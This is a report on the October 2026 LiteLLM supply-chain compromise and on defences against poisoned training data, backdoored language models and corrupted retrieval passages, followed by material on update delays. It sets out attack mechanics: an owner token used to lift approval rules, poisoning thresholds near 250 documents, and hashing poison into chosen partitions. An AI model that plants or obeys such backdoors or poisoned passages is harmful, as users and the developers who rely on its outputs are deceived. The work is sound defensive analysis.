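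According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker began adding throwaway branches to two internal repositories at 22:11 UTC on 10 October. Workflows on those branches sent out the secrets available to automated jobs, and the attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later. Deleting 6,000 old branches in March could not prevent this, because the attacker created new ones.

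From the workflows, the attacker obtained the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer privileges. The attacker also obtained tokens for other internal systems and searched those systems mainly for keys to AI model providers. LiteLLM had removed the long-lived PyPI token from its pipeline, but automated jobs could still read personal tokens that were just as useful to an attacker. If those jobs had relied on the temporary token that GitHub issues for each run, the attacker could have acted as only one person instead of three.

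### The approval rule that worked once

The attacker wanted the release pipeline to fetch its code from a lookalike GitHub account, "Berri-AI" instead of LiteLLM's own "BerriAI". The attacker first proposed the change to the release repository in the ordinary way, but could not get the approval needed to merge it. The attacker then used the owner's token to disable the restrictions and push the change directly.

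The failed attempt is good evidence that the separate repository and its approval rule were worth having. They would probably have stopped an attacker who held only the two engineers' tokens. They did not stop this attacker, who also held the owner's token, because an owner can remove the rule.

The pipeline still needed one account to start the release and another to approve it. Normally the approval had to come from the account tied to the office device. But earlier that week, LiteLLM had started letting any two engineers start and approve a release, because it wanted to publish more often for a while and to copy bug fixes into older versions. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

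LiteLLM points out that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the device requirement anyway. If so, the attack could have succeeded without the exception, but the exception saved the attacker from making another conspicuous change. LiteLLM believes the attacker used the engineers' tokens to avoid standing out in the audit logs. The attacker had held the owner's token for almost eleven days and published in the same week as the exception, though the timing could be a coincidence.

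A narrower exception might have kept most of the benefit. If LiteLLM had relaxed the rule only for bug fixes to older versions, the exception would not have covered 1.107.0, which was a new version. The relaxed rule also required only two accounts, so one person with two stolen tokens could satisfy it. A physical device is a stronger safeguard, especially if it holds the signing key and users check the signatures, because an attacker who changes a GitHub setting still doesn't have the key.

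### Controls with one owner

In its first account, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The controls were separate but not statistically independent. Suppose publishing a malicious release requires defeating three controls, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.01³, or one in a million. If an owner's token can switch off all three, and there is a 1% chance that it is stolen, the total chance rises to about 1%, ten thousand times higher.

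Adding a fourth control under the same owner would barely change that figure, but halving the chance of token theft would halve it. The owner's account acts as a shared component of every segment it governs, like a package that every segment installs.

A company cannot remove this risk entirely, because somebody needs the authority to change the rules. It can reserve that authority for an account that no program uses and that its holder does not use for everyday work. It can also put the release repository in a separate GitHub organisation with a different owner, so that a token stolen from the main organisation cannot change the repository's rules.

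Alerts about rule changes would help if they reached someone in time. The attacker altered the release repository between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, at least half an hour before the malicious package appeared. It was about 3 to 4 a.m. at LiteLLM's office, so automatically blocking publication after any rule change would have been more reliable than an alert.

### Two hours on public registries

The table combines the times from LiteLLM and The Hacker News for 21 October.

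| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the restrictions and redirects the release pipeline |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious container images appear |
| 11:53 | The attacker begins deleting the records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious releases |
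| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the container images |

The package was available for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the container images for up to 2 hours and 34 minutes. The images stayed up longer because LiteLLM had to wake the few people with access to its Docker registry. Restricting access slows the response in an emergency, so where a registry allows it, a company can give more people permission to withdraw a release than to publish one.

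Users of LiteLLM's official container image had escaped the March attack, but this time the compromised pipeline built the image too. The tag "latest" and two similar tags, which by design move to each new version, also pointed to the malicious release, so people could receive 1.107.0 without requesting it. One of these tags was "main-stable", an old tag that LiteLLM had hoped to stop publishing on 1 September, according to its *Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot* (2026). The rule against moving a version's tag offered no protection because the attacker published a new version.

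*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports three added files in the package. Two of them ran whenever Python started, as did the file added to version 1.82.8 in March. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), also describes credential theft through Python's startup mechanism. The malware collected cloud credentials, login keys, browser passwords and the model providers' keys stored in a LiteLLM gateway's database.

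It also installed a background program that repeated the theft every hour and fetched more code to run. A company that replaced its keys before removing this program could have had the new ones stolen within an hour. The Korean summary therefore tells users to delete the malicious files first, then reinstall version 1.106.2 and replace every secret that the machine could reach.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). That is less than half of PyPI's figure of over 119,000 for March, when the malicious versions were available for about 50 minutes longer. Martin's opening sentence treats each download as a separate user when it describes tens of thousands of affected users.

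Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models each account could use. PyPI had withdrawn the package almost three hours before that. Wiz recognised a pattern known as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on stolen accounts at the owners' expense. This is consistent with the search for model providers' keys inside LiteLLM's own systems. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

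Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack, but Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified.

### The enterprise release that escaped

LiteLLM says that customers running its private enterprise release were not affected. They received the software from a registry where the malicious version never appeared, which protected them from this attack whether or not they had segmented their networks.

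The enterprise customers' escape doesn't show that the private registry could have withstood the attacker, since LiteLLM describes no attempt to publish there. The attacker had owner access to all of the company's GitHub repositories, and might have been able to alter the enterprise release too if it came from one of them. They may have ignored the private registry because the public ones reach far more people. An enterprise customer could still have been exposed if, for example, one of its developers had installed the public package on a laptop.

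### What LiteLLM changed after October

LiteLLM has since acknowledged that its hardening after March did not prevent the October attack. In its root-cause report, the company calls the incident a strong illustration of the risks of failing to replace an exposed key. That is correct, but it explains only part of what happened. Companies will sometimes leak a key and miss it, and this leak was so damaging because the key led to an owner's token.

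LiteLLM responded to the credential theft by locking its public registries and removing every account from its GitHub organisation except one it was confident the attacker had not touched. It then began revoking every token for its internal systems and outside suppliers, whether or not it had evidence of theft. These steps close off the attacker's access, but the same weakness would return if engineers later gave another experimental system an owner's token. A rule against storing such tokens in any automated system would address the cause more directly.

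The new signing method solves a different problem, the theft of signing keys. LiteLLM had signed its container images with a stored key, which a thief could use on their own computer. It replaced the key on 23 October, although GitHub did not show the commit containing the new key as verified until a week later. Since 15 November, LiteLLM has used keyless signing, which applies the idea behind trusted publishing to signatures. The pipeline proves its identity for each release and signs with a temporary key, so there is no permanent signing key to steal.

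Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) tells users to check that an image's signature came from the official release workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository. This check would expose an image signed elsewhere or from a throwaway branch. It would very probably have accepted the October images, because the attacker changed the official repository and then ran the official workflow. The signature identifies the workflow but does not show that the workflow fetched its code from the right place.

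Other changes have less to do with the attack:

| Change | What it addresses | Bearing on October |
|---|---|---|
| Releases on Tuesday mornings instead of Saturdays, from November | Timing of planned releases | Small, since the attacker chose their own time |
| One-month trial of a long-term support version | Users who want to stay on one version for longer | Could ease the pressure for frequent updates, but may require more backported fixes |
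| Private registry for the most severe security fixes | Attackers who study a public fix and exploit systems that have not installed it | None |
| Code review by the security company Trail of Bits | Flaws in LiteLLM's own program | None, since the attacker used valid tokens |

Six days after the attack, LiteLLM (2026) announced the private registry, which it says gives organisations time to install a fix before the public announcement reveals the flaw. The registry is not a remedy for the attack, despite its timing. If an attacker again controlled the release process, a second registry would help only if that attacker could not publish to it.

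The regular release timetable could help detect malicious versions if LiteLLM treated any unscheduled release as suspicious. The malicious version appeared at 4:39 on a Wednesday morning, Pacific time. But frequent urgent fixes would weaken this signal, and LiteLLM was pushing for more of them that week.

Singh's analysis suggests that comparing a release with the public repository is a stronger check, and outsiders can do it without trusting LiteLLM's accounts. The source files published with 1.107.0 contained a line, absent from every public commit in LiteLLM's repository, that instructed the build tool to include the attacker's folder. The release also didn't match its label on GitHub, which pointed to code marked as version 1.108.0. Both release candidates for 1.107.0 were clean, so testing them would not have revealed the malware.

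A simple comparison with the public source would also have raised false alarms. Singh found that the build had edited four other files, and legitimate releases contained the same edits. An automated check would need to reproduce those edits or recognise them as harmless before it could reliably block a release that differed from its source.

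## Dividing training data and combining separate models

A developer can limit the damage from poisoned training data by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each part and having the models vote. Poison in one part then affects only one model, much as a network barrier keeps an intruder in one segment, and the other models can outvote it. This is useful because training data has no clean original to check it against, whereas an outsider can sometimes catch a tampered software release by comparing it with the project's public source code.

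### How a vote can come with a guarantee

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a method with a mathematical guarantee. It applies to classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers:

1. Compute a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k.
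2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed order and fixed random numbers, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the developer instead assigned examples to the parts in rotation, inserting one near the start would move every later example to a different part and could change all k models. With the hash, inserting or removing one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

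Suppose the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b. The most an attacker can do with one change is to move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After m changes the winner has a − m votes and the runner-up has b + m, so the winner is still level or ahead as long as m is no more than

(a − b) / 2, rounded down.

A draw is enough only if the tie-breaking rule favours the winner. Levine and Feizi break ties using a fixed order of the answers. If the runner-up comes earlier in that order, the winner must stay at least one vote ahead, and the limit becomes (a − b − 1) / 2, rounded down.

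If 50 models vote 35 to 15, the gap is 20, and 10 changes to the training data can at worst bring the vote to 25–25. The winning answer therefore survives 10 changes if ties go in its favor and 9 if they go against it. When there are more than two possible answers, the developer repeats the calculation for each rival and takes the lowest result. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered version may belong in a different part, so 10 changes cover five altered examples.

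The guarantee holds whatever the poison contains, and the developer does not need to start with a clean dataset. Even if some of the 50 models are already poisoned, a vote of 35 to 15 means the ensemble (the group of models) would have given the same answer if any nine of its training examples had been removed.

### Accuracy and cost

Dividing the data into more parts means an attacker must change more votes, but each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on handwritten digits, small photographs in ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and German traffic signs. In the table, "changes survived" is the number of insertions or removals the method could withstand while still guaranteeing a correct answer for half of the test images. The last column is their training time per model multiplied by the number of models.

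| Images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived | Training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None | 5 hours |
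| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |

On the digits, each of the 3,000 models trained on about 20 images and got only half of its answers right, but the combined vote was right 93% of the time. On the photographs, the ensemble of 50 could withstand nine changes, but it was about 20 percentage points less accurate than a single network of the same design trained on all 50,000 photographs, which exceeds 90%. Dividing the photographs into 250 parts lowered both accuracy and protection, because the votes of models trained on only 200 photographs each were too divided to produce wide margins.

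This trade-off may be close to unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs n clean examples to answer correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. If the conjecture is right, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as few examples as any method can.

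Training an ensemble need not take longer than training one model, since each example still goes to only one model. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used narrower networks as the number of parts grew. With 16 parts and 1.28 million images, total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9. Classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14, because every model has to process every input.

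### Getting more from the same votes

Later researchers strengthened the guarantee. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several overlapping training sets, which gives better protection but multiplies the computation needed for training. In *Run-Off Election* (2023), Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues added a second round of voting. Suppose 50 models give 22 votes to "cat", 16 to "dog" and 4 to each of three other animals. If ties go to "cat", it still wins after any three models change their votes. In the second round, the twelve models that chose other animals choose between "cat" and "dog". If eight of them choose "cat", it leads 30 to 20 and still wins after five changes.

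With this run-off and 32 networks trained on each of the 50 parts, the number of changes tolerated on CIFAR-10 rose from 9 to at least 18. The run-off itself needs no extra training. In one comparison, training the networks for it took about 3 hours, while training a version of Finite Aggregation took 47 hours.

All these guarantees assume the worst case, in which one changed example is always enough to change its model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many wrong labels it would take to change each model's vote. Using this calculation, dividing CIFAR-10 into 10 parts withstood up to 26.5% more wrong labels than dividing it into 1,000 parts did under the older calculation. The result covers only attacks that change labels, and the exact calculation applies to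 idealised networks of infinite width. Still, the result suggests that developers can get useful guarantees without dividing their data so finely.

### Why language models are harder

The largest model in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Dividing that text into 50 parts leaves 5.2 billion tokens each, which suits a model of 260 million parameters at the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Training all 50 would take only about a fiftieth of the computing power used for the original model, but 50 models that small are a poor substitute for one large one. Keeping every model at full size would require 50 separate collections of 260 billion tokens and 50 times the original computing power.

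Text is also hard to vote on. If a customer asks about a late cancellation, 50 assistants may write 50 different sentences with the same meaning, and each sentence gets one vote. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on one token at a time and then all continue from the winner. This makes the votes comparable, but the guarantee for each token holds only if the attacker has not changed an earlier one. With 20 models trained on separate parts of a preference dataset, simple voting could guarantee about the first six tokens of an answer against one changed example, but less than one token on average against nine.

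Many changes to an output's wording are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also calculate a less demanding measure, the number of training examples an attacker would need to change to produce a particular harmful output. To test this on an agent that chooses between tools, they divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to obtain a different valid tool call.

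The ensemble chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The guarantee therefore also covers some wrong choices. Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware.

Voting can also help where the guarantee does not apply. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset with attacks that targeted names such as Tesla. The most successful attack worked on 48.9% of prompts with a single model and on 5.7% with an ensemble of 20. All 20 models had presumably trained on some of the poison, but the planted behaviour probably rarely won a majority for any one token because each model showed it only some of the time and at different points in the text.

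### What the 250-document result might mean for a vote

If 50 models all agree, the guarantee covers at most 25 poisoned documents, because it assumes that one document can change a model's vote. Souly and colleagues found that a simple backdoor needed about 250 documents in models of very different sizes. The table illustrates what an attacker would need if this number also applied to each of 50 separately trained models. The last column uses the rate at which planted comments survived filtering in Graf and colleagues' tests.

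| Target | Poisoned documents | Web pages to try |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 250 | About 190,000 |
| 26 of 50 models, if the attacker can choose the parts | 6,500 | About 5 million |
| 26 of 50 models, if the documents scatter evenly | About 12,500 | About 9.5 million |

To choose which part of the training data each document goes into, an attacker would have to know the hash function and adjust the document until it hashed to that part. A developer can prevent this by including a secret number in the hash.

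No experiment has shown that the premise holds for an ensemble. The smallest training sets in the gibberish experiment had about 6 billion tokens, so parts of 5.2 billion tokens would be slightly smaller than any it tested. Backdoors that are more useful to an attacker may also need a different number of documents.

Dividing the data could even help the attacker if the poison's effect depends on the percentage of examples poisoned, as it does with the poison of Draganov and colleagues. If 40% of the examples have to be poisoned, an attacker would need 8,000 poisoned examples to control a single model trained on 20,000. If the developer divided the same data into 50 parts of 400 and trained a model on each, the attacker would need only 160 per model. An attacker who could choose which parts to poison would then control 26 of the 50 models, a majority, with 4,160 poisoned examples, about half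 as many as before.

### Removing bad data after training

Training models separately also makes it easier to remove poisoned data once someone finds it. Bourtoule and colleagues introduced SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated") training in *Machine Unlearning* (2021) to handle requests from people who want a company to delete their data. The developer trains one model on each part of the data, adding the part in slices and saving a copy of the model before each slice. To remove an example, the developer returns to the copy saved before that example's slice and retrains from there without the example. The other models stay the same, and the ensemble still combines all the models' answers.

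SISA removed data 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch on a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers. On the much larger ImageNet collection, it was only 1.36 times faster, even though the models started from weights already trained on other data.

How much retraining this saves depends on where the bad data is. If 250 poisoned documents are all in one of 50 equal parts, the developer has to retrain on at most 2% of the data. If a hash has scattered them, the chance that any particular part contains none of them is 0.98²⁵⁰, or about 0.6%, so the developer has to retrain on almost all the data. Dividing the data by supplier keeps each supplier's poisoned documents in one part and limits a dishonest supplier to one vote. However, a model trained on only one supplier's data may perform poorly on anything that data doesn't cover.

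Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) encountered this weakness and worked around it in *FlexOlmo*. They began with a public model of 7 billion parameters and trained separate versions on news, computer code, academic papers and other collections. Across 31 tasks, the public model averaged 42.4 points, while the version trained further on code averaged only 30.7. FlexOlmo therefore combines modules within one model instead of having separate models vote. Each data owner trains an extra module alongside a frozen copy of the public model, so that the module learns to work with it. A component called a router then selects which modules to use for each token at each layer. The combined model averaged 52.4.

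Anyone running FlexOlmo can leave out a module without retraining. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks. If the news supplier turned out to have poisoned its data, removing the module would also remove everything the model had learned from that supplier.

Until somebody discovers the poison, though, FlexOlmo offers less protection than a majority vote. When the router selects a poisoned module, that module contributes directly to the output, and the other modules cannot outvote it. Each owner also trains the part of the router that directs text to its own module, which a malicious owner might abuse. Shi and colleagues built the system for organisations that cannot share their data. They measured its performance and how much training text an outsider could extract, but not its resistance to poisoning.

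*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026), a successor to FlexOlmo, extends the idea to later training, where it is harder to remove a module's influence completely. It combines modules for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The combined model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 from retraining on everything together, and a developer can replace one module by retraining only that module and the router. But freezing all the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, made the modules much worse at this stage, so the method lets some training runs change the shared layers and averages the resulting versions. Deleting a poisoned module would leave its influence in that average, so the developer would have to keep the separate versions and average them again without the poisoned one.

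### Isolating retrieved passages

Dividing the training data does not protect the documents that an assistant looks up while it answers. Ordinary retrieval puts all the passages into one prompt, where a single malicious passage can override the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, propose a system called RobustRAG that keeps the passages apart. One version works as follows:

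1. The system retrieves ten passages and asks the model the question ten times, with a different passage each time.
2. It discards replies of "I don't know" and extracts keywords from the rest, counting each keyword once per reply.
3. It keeps only keywords that appear in enough replies. With ten usable replies, the default minimum for short answers is two.
4. It asks the question again and gives the model only those keywords.

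If one passage claims that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain, "Fuji" appears in only one reply, so RobustRAG drops it. Without an attack, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions about recent news correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that no single malicious passage among the ten retrieved would lead to a wrong answer, whatever its wording. Attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against ordinary retrieval succeeded at most 15% of the time against RobustRAG.

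The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds passages, and someone who can add one document to a collection can often add several. *ShieldRAG* (2026) tested RobustRAG with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, on three sets of questions and a mixture of attacks. The attacks succeeded on 15% to 22% of questions at the lowest of five levels of poisoning, and on 56% to 84% at the highest. ShieldRAG's own defence did much better. On one of the sets, attacks succeeded on 5% of questions when the attacker planted five documents per question.

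Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that robust answers are possible only when useful passages outnumber malicious ones. If a single help page states the refund deadline, an attacker needs to plant only one page to match it. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) addresses this by giving more weight to documents that rank higher or come from more reliable sources. Xiang and colleagues ignore rank because attackers can manipulate it. Their caution makes sense for web searches, where people work hard to push pages up the results. A company searching its own help pages knows which ones its staff wrote, and it would lose useful information by ignoring that.

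Voting is less useful at the earlier stage of choosing which documents to retrieve. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) explains that Deep Partition Aggregation's guarantee applies to a single winner, whereas retrieval returns several documents, and a poisoned document only has to be one of them. *PRA-RAG* (2026) therefore assumes that some poisoned documents will be retrieved and calculates an upper limit on how far they can shift the meaning of the combined result.

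### What the models still share

Each of these methods separates some components and leaves others in common.

| Method | What it separates | What the parts still share |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation and SISA, with models trained from scratch | Training examples | The training software |
| The tool-calling ensemble of Ghitu and Wicker | Fine-tuning examples | The base model |
| FlexOlmo | Each owner's data and module | The public model |
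| RobustRAG | Retrieved passages | The language model and the search program |

The guarantee of Deep Partition Aggregation holds if each change to the data affects only one model, even when the models' mistakes are not independent. Poison in a shared base model breaks this condition because it can affect every model built on that base. All 500 models in the tool-calling experiment started from the same weights, so a backdoor in those weights could have changed all 500 votes. The guarantee of 249 changes covers only the fine-tuning examples, so it does not protect against that attack.

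Sharing is tempting because it makes the models much more accurate. Levine and Feizi designed a variant to defend against attackers who can change labels but not images. Every model learns visual features from the whole collection without labels, then trains on the labels from only its own part. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.5% to 89.0%, and the guarantee covered up to 392 wrong labels for half of the test images. This is safe only if the images are clean. Developers who fine-tune many copies of one language model also gain accuracy by sharing, but they have to trust the base model.

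Voting between models from different suppliers relies on a looser kind of independence. If five models each err 10% of the time, a majority errs in about 0.9% of cases when their errors are unrelated, but in 10% when they all make the same mistakes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models with overlapping training data acquire common biases, which makes full independence unattainable. One poisoned page in Common Crawl could likewise reach several of the models.

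The Australian agency and its partners recommend ensembles as a defence against poisoned data and poisoned models. They suggest training models on different datasets or subsets, comparing the outputs and investigating any component that produces different results. This takes less computing than a guaranteed vote because two or three models may be enough. But a comparison before release would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, so the company would have to keep running the extra models after release. The agencies warn that ensembles are complex, need more resources and may not be practical where the risk is low.

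The booking company could not afford to pretrain 50 separate language models, but it could afford 50 small classifiers that decide whether to approve a refund, refuse it or pass it to a person. The classifiers choose among only three answers, and the company can train them from scratch on its own past cases, divided among them using a secret hash. A language model could still write the reply to the customer. A backdoor in that model could produce a misleading message, but it could not approve a refund as long as the classifiers read the booking record directly and not the model's summary of it.

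## Delaying updates and using different suppliers

Even if the booking company puts its twelve national assistants on separate networks, one bad package compromises all of them if they download it on the same morning. To avoid this, the company can delay or stagger updates, so that the registry has time to withdraw a bad version before most of the assistants install it. It can also use different components in different assistants, so that no single component is in all twelve.

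### Fixed versions

Pinning a version means telling the installer to fetch one exact release and ignore newer ones. LiteLLM says pinning is why the March 2026 attack did not affect its official container image. This is the company's account of its own product, but it is consistent with the attackers having uploaded the malicious versions directly to PyPI.

Pinning a version protects more when engineers change it less often. The bad versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, so a server that fetched the latest version at one random moment that day had about an 11% chance of receiving one. Engineers who moved to the latest version at one random moment that month had about a 0.35% chance.

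A version number does not guarantee the same code. In the Trivy attack, the attackers moved old version labels to their own code. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing token could also add a new file to an old release on PyPI. The developer Willison quotes PyPI's Seth Larson as saying that the registry now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, and that PyPI knew of no attacker who had exploited the gap. Recording a hash for each file solves both problems, because the installer then rejects any file that doesn't match. PyPI warns that "pip freeze", a common command for listing installed packages, records versions but not hashes.

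The list also has to include transitive dependencies. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated a year of npm updates to see what happens when a project pins only its direct dependencies to fixed versions. In projects with at least 498 total dependencies, this increased exposure to malicious updates. npm can install several versions of a package side by side, so a project may get both an old pinned copy and a newer one, each with unpinned dependencies of its own.

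A lock file avoids this for an application, but not for the users of a library. He et al. estimate that fixing the dependency versions in 100 carefully chosen packages would reduce the average spread of malicious updates across npm by nearly 30%. If packages could pass on their complete lists of dependency versions, the reduction could reach 75%.

Agent add-ons should also specify an exact version of each dependency. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which a harmless script named a dependency but no version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong, because no malicious code existed yet. Once an attacker published a malicious version of the dependency, the script would fetch that version the next time it ran.

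### Waiting a week

Engineers have to update eventually, but they can do so more safely by using a "cooldown", which makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age. In November 2025 the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten prominent supply-chain attacks from 2024 and 2025. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package managers need to cool down* that eight of them had a window of opportunity of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have avoided most of them. Woodruff calculated that fourteen days would have avoided all but one.

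Later data support a short wait even more strongly. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40.

The table compares five attacks with waits of one, three and seven days.

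| Attack | Time available | Shortest wait that would have avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | One day |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | One day |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About five days | Seven days |
| xz, 2024 | About five weeks | None of the three |
| A PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud keys | March 2021 to November 2024 | None of the three |

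A one-day wait would also have kept out the October 2026 LiteLLM release, which PyPI withdrew in under two hours. The xz attack was different because the attacker had spent years gaining the trust of the maintainer of xz, a compression tool used across Linux. An engineer found the backdoor only after noticing that a system was running slowly. *CHASE* (2026) reports that the package in the last row reached 37,100 downloads.

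These figures probably overstate the benefit of waiting, because they cannot include undiscovered attacks. Waiting also does little against a backdoor in a model's weights, which may go unnoticed for years if nobody happens to use the trigger.

Only 135 of 1,462 popular projects adopted waiting periods in the first ten months after GitHub added them to Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026). Of the settings with a general delay, 64% set it to seven days. GitHub has since made three days the default. The package manager pnpm now waits one day by default, but Santos-Grueiro points out that it will still install a release less than a day old if no older one meets the project's requirements.

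### If everyone waits

insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, argues that past attacks cannot show how well waiting would work if everyone did it. Those attacks happened when many people updated at once, and attackers would adapt to a slower world. They could, for example, write malware that does nothing for the first ten days. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, makes a moral objection: people who wait are relying on others to install the bad release and get hacked first.

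According to *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026), Woodruff answers that security companies have a financial incentive to find malware quickly, so nobody has to fall victim first. He also thinks some people will always update immediately. In carlana's forum thread about Paterson's essay, Woodruff cited the LiteLLM attack as one that scanning companies had detected without needing victims.

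The record of the March attack does not support that example. Scanners may have flagged the package independently, but a victim, Callum McMahon, appears to have been the first to report it to PyPI, after the malware crashed his laptop.

Other cases fit Woodruff's argument better. Three days later, PyPI automatically quarantined the malicious Telnyx release because trusted reporters had flagged it. Researchers were already looking for the group's malware by then, which probably helped. In October, a researcher at a security company reported the malicious LiteLLM release 27 minutes after it appeared.

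Tests show that scanners can find malware without anyone having to be infected first. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that checked 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and averaged about 2.5 malicious packages and two false alarms a day. The scanner in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) flagged 233 of 8,249 new packages in three months, 219 of which were missing from two widely used databases of known threats.

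Some people would still update early even if most waited. LiteLLM's bad versions had 119,000 downloads in March. If 90% of those had been delayed, about 12,000 would still have gone ahead. That might be enough for somebody to notice a crash, but it does not answer Paterson's moral objection.

Paterson proposes that registries hold every new release in a queue before making it public. Scanners and volunteers could examine the release during that time, and the registry could notify the maintainers, who would notice if they had not made the release. The queue would also protect people who never set a waiting period. Debian similarly holds new versions, normally for 2 to 10 days, before they enter its "testing" distribution. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better in principle, but thinks it would be harder to introduce because registries would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip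 it.

### Urgent fixes

A company that waits a week for every update also leaves known security flaws open for a week. PyPI therefore recommends combining a waiting period with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and the similar tool Renovate skip the wait for security updates by default.

Attackers could abuse this exception. As insanitybit points out, someone who controls a package could register a vulnerability in an older version and present the malicious release as the fix. Any tool that skips the wait for security fixes might then install it immediately. But announcing a vulnerability attracts attention, which attackers usually want to avoid.

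Letting a person make the exception is safer. Cargo, the package manager for the Rust language, does this in an experimental feature that Nesbitt describes. An engineer who needs a recent fix names its exact version, and the lock file records the choice. The engineer could also compare the release with the project's public source code before adopting it, which would have revealed the attacker's additions to LiteLLM in October.

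### Staged rollout and the CrowdStrike failure

In a staged rollout, a supplier or a company sends an update to a few machines first and continues only if nothing goes wrong. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike skipped this step when it sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The fault, which was accidental, made Falcon read beyond the end of a list in memory, and this crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

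If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since started releasing this kind of file in stages. Before the failure, customers could delay new versions of the Falcon program, but that setting did not cover configuration files. A company that pins its package versions but calls a hosted model has a similar gap, because the provider can change the model without releasing a new package.

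The booking company can update a different country's assistant each day. If PyPI withdraws a bad release within three hours, only the first assistant installs it. Even if the release stays up for two and a half days, the longest known time among Santos-Grueiro's cases, only three assistants install it. The barriers between the networks can then protect the others, because they are still running the old version. The company should start with the assistant whose credentials would be least useful to a thief.

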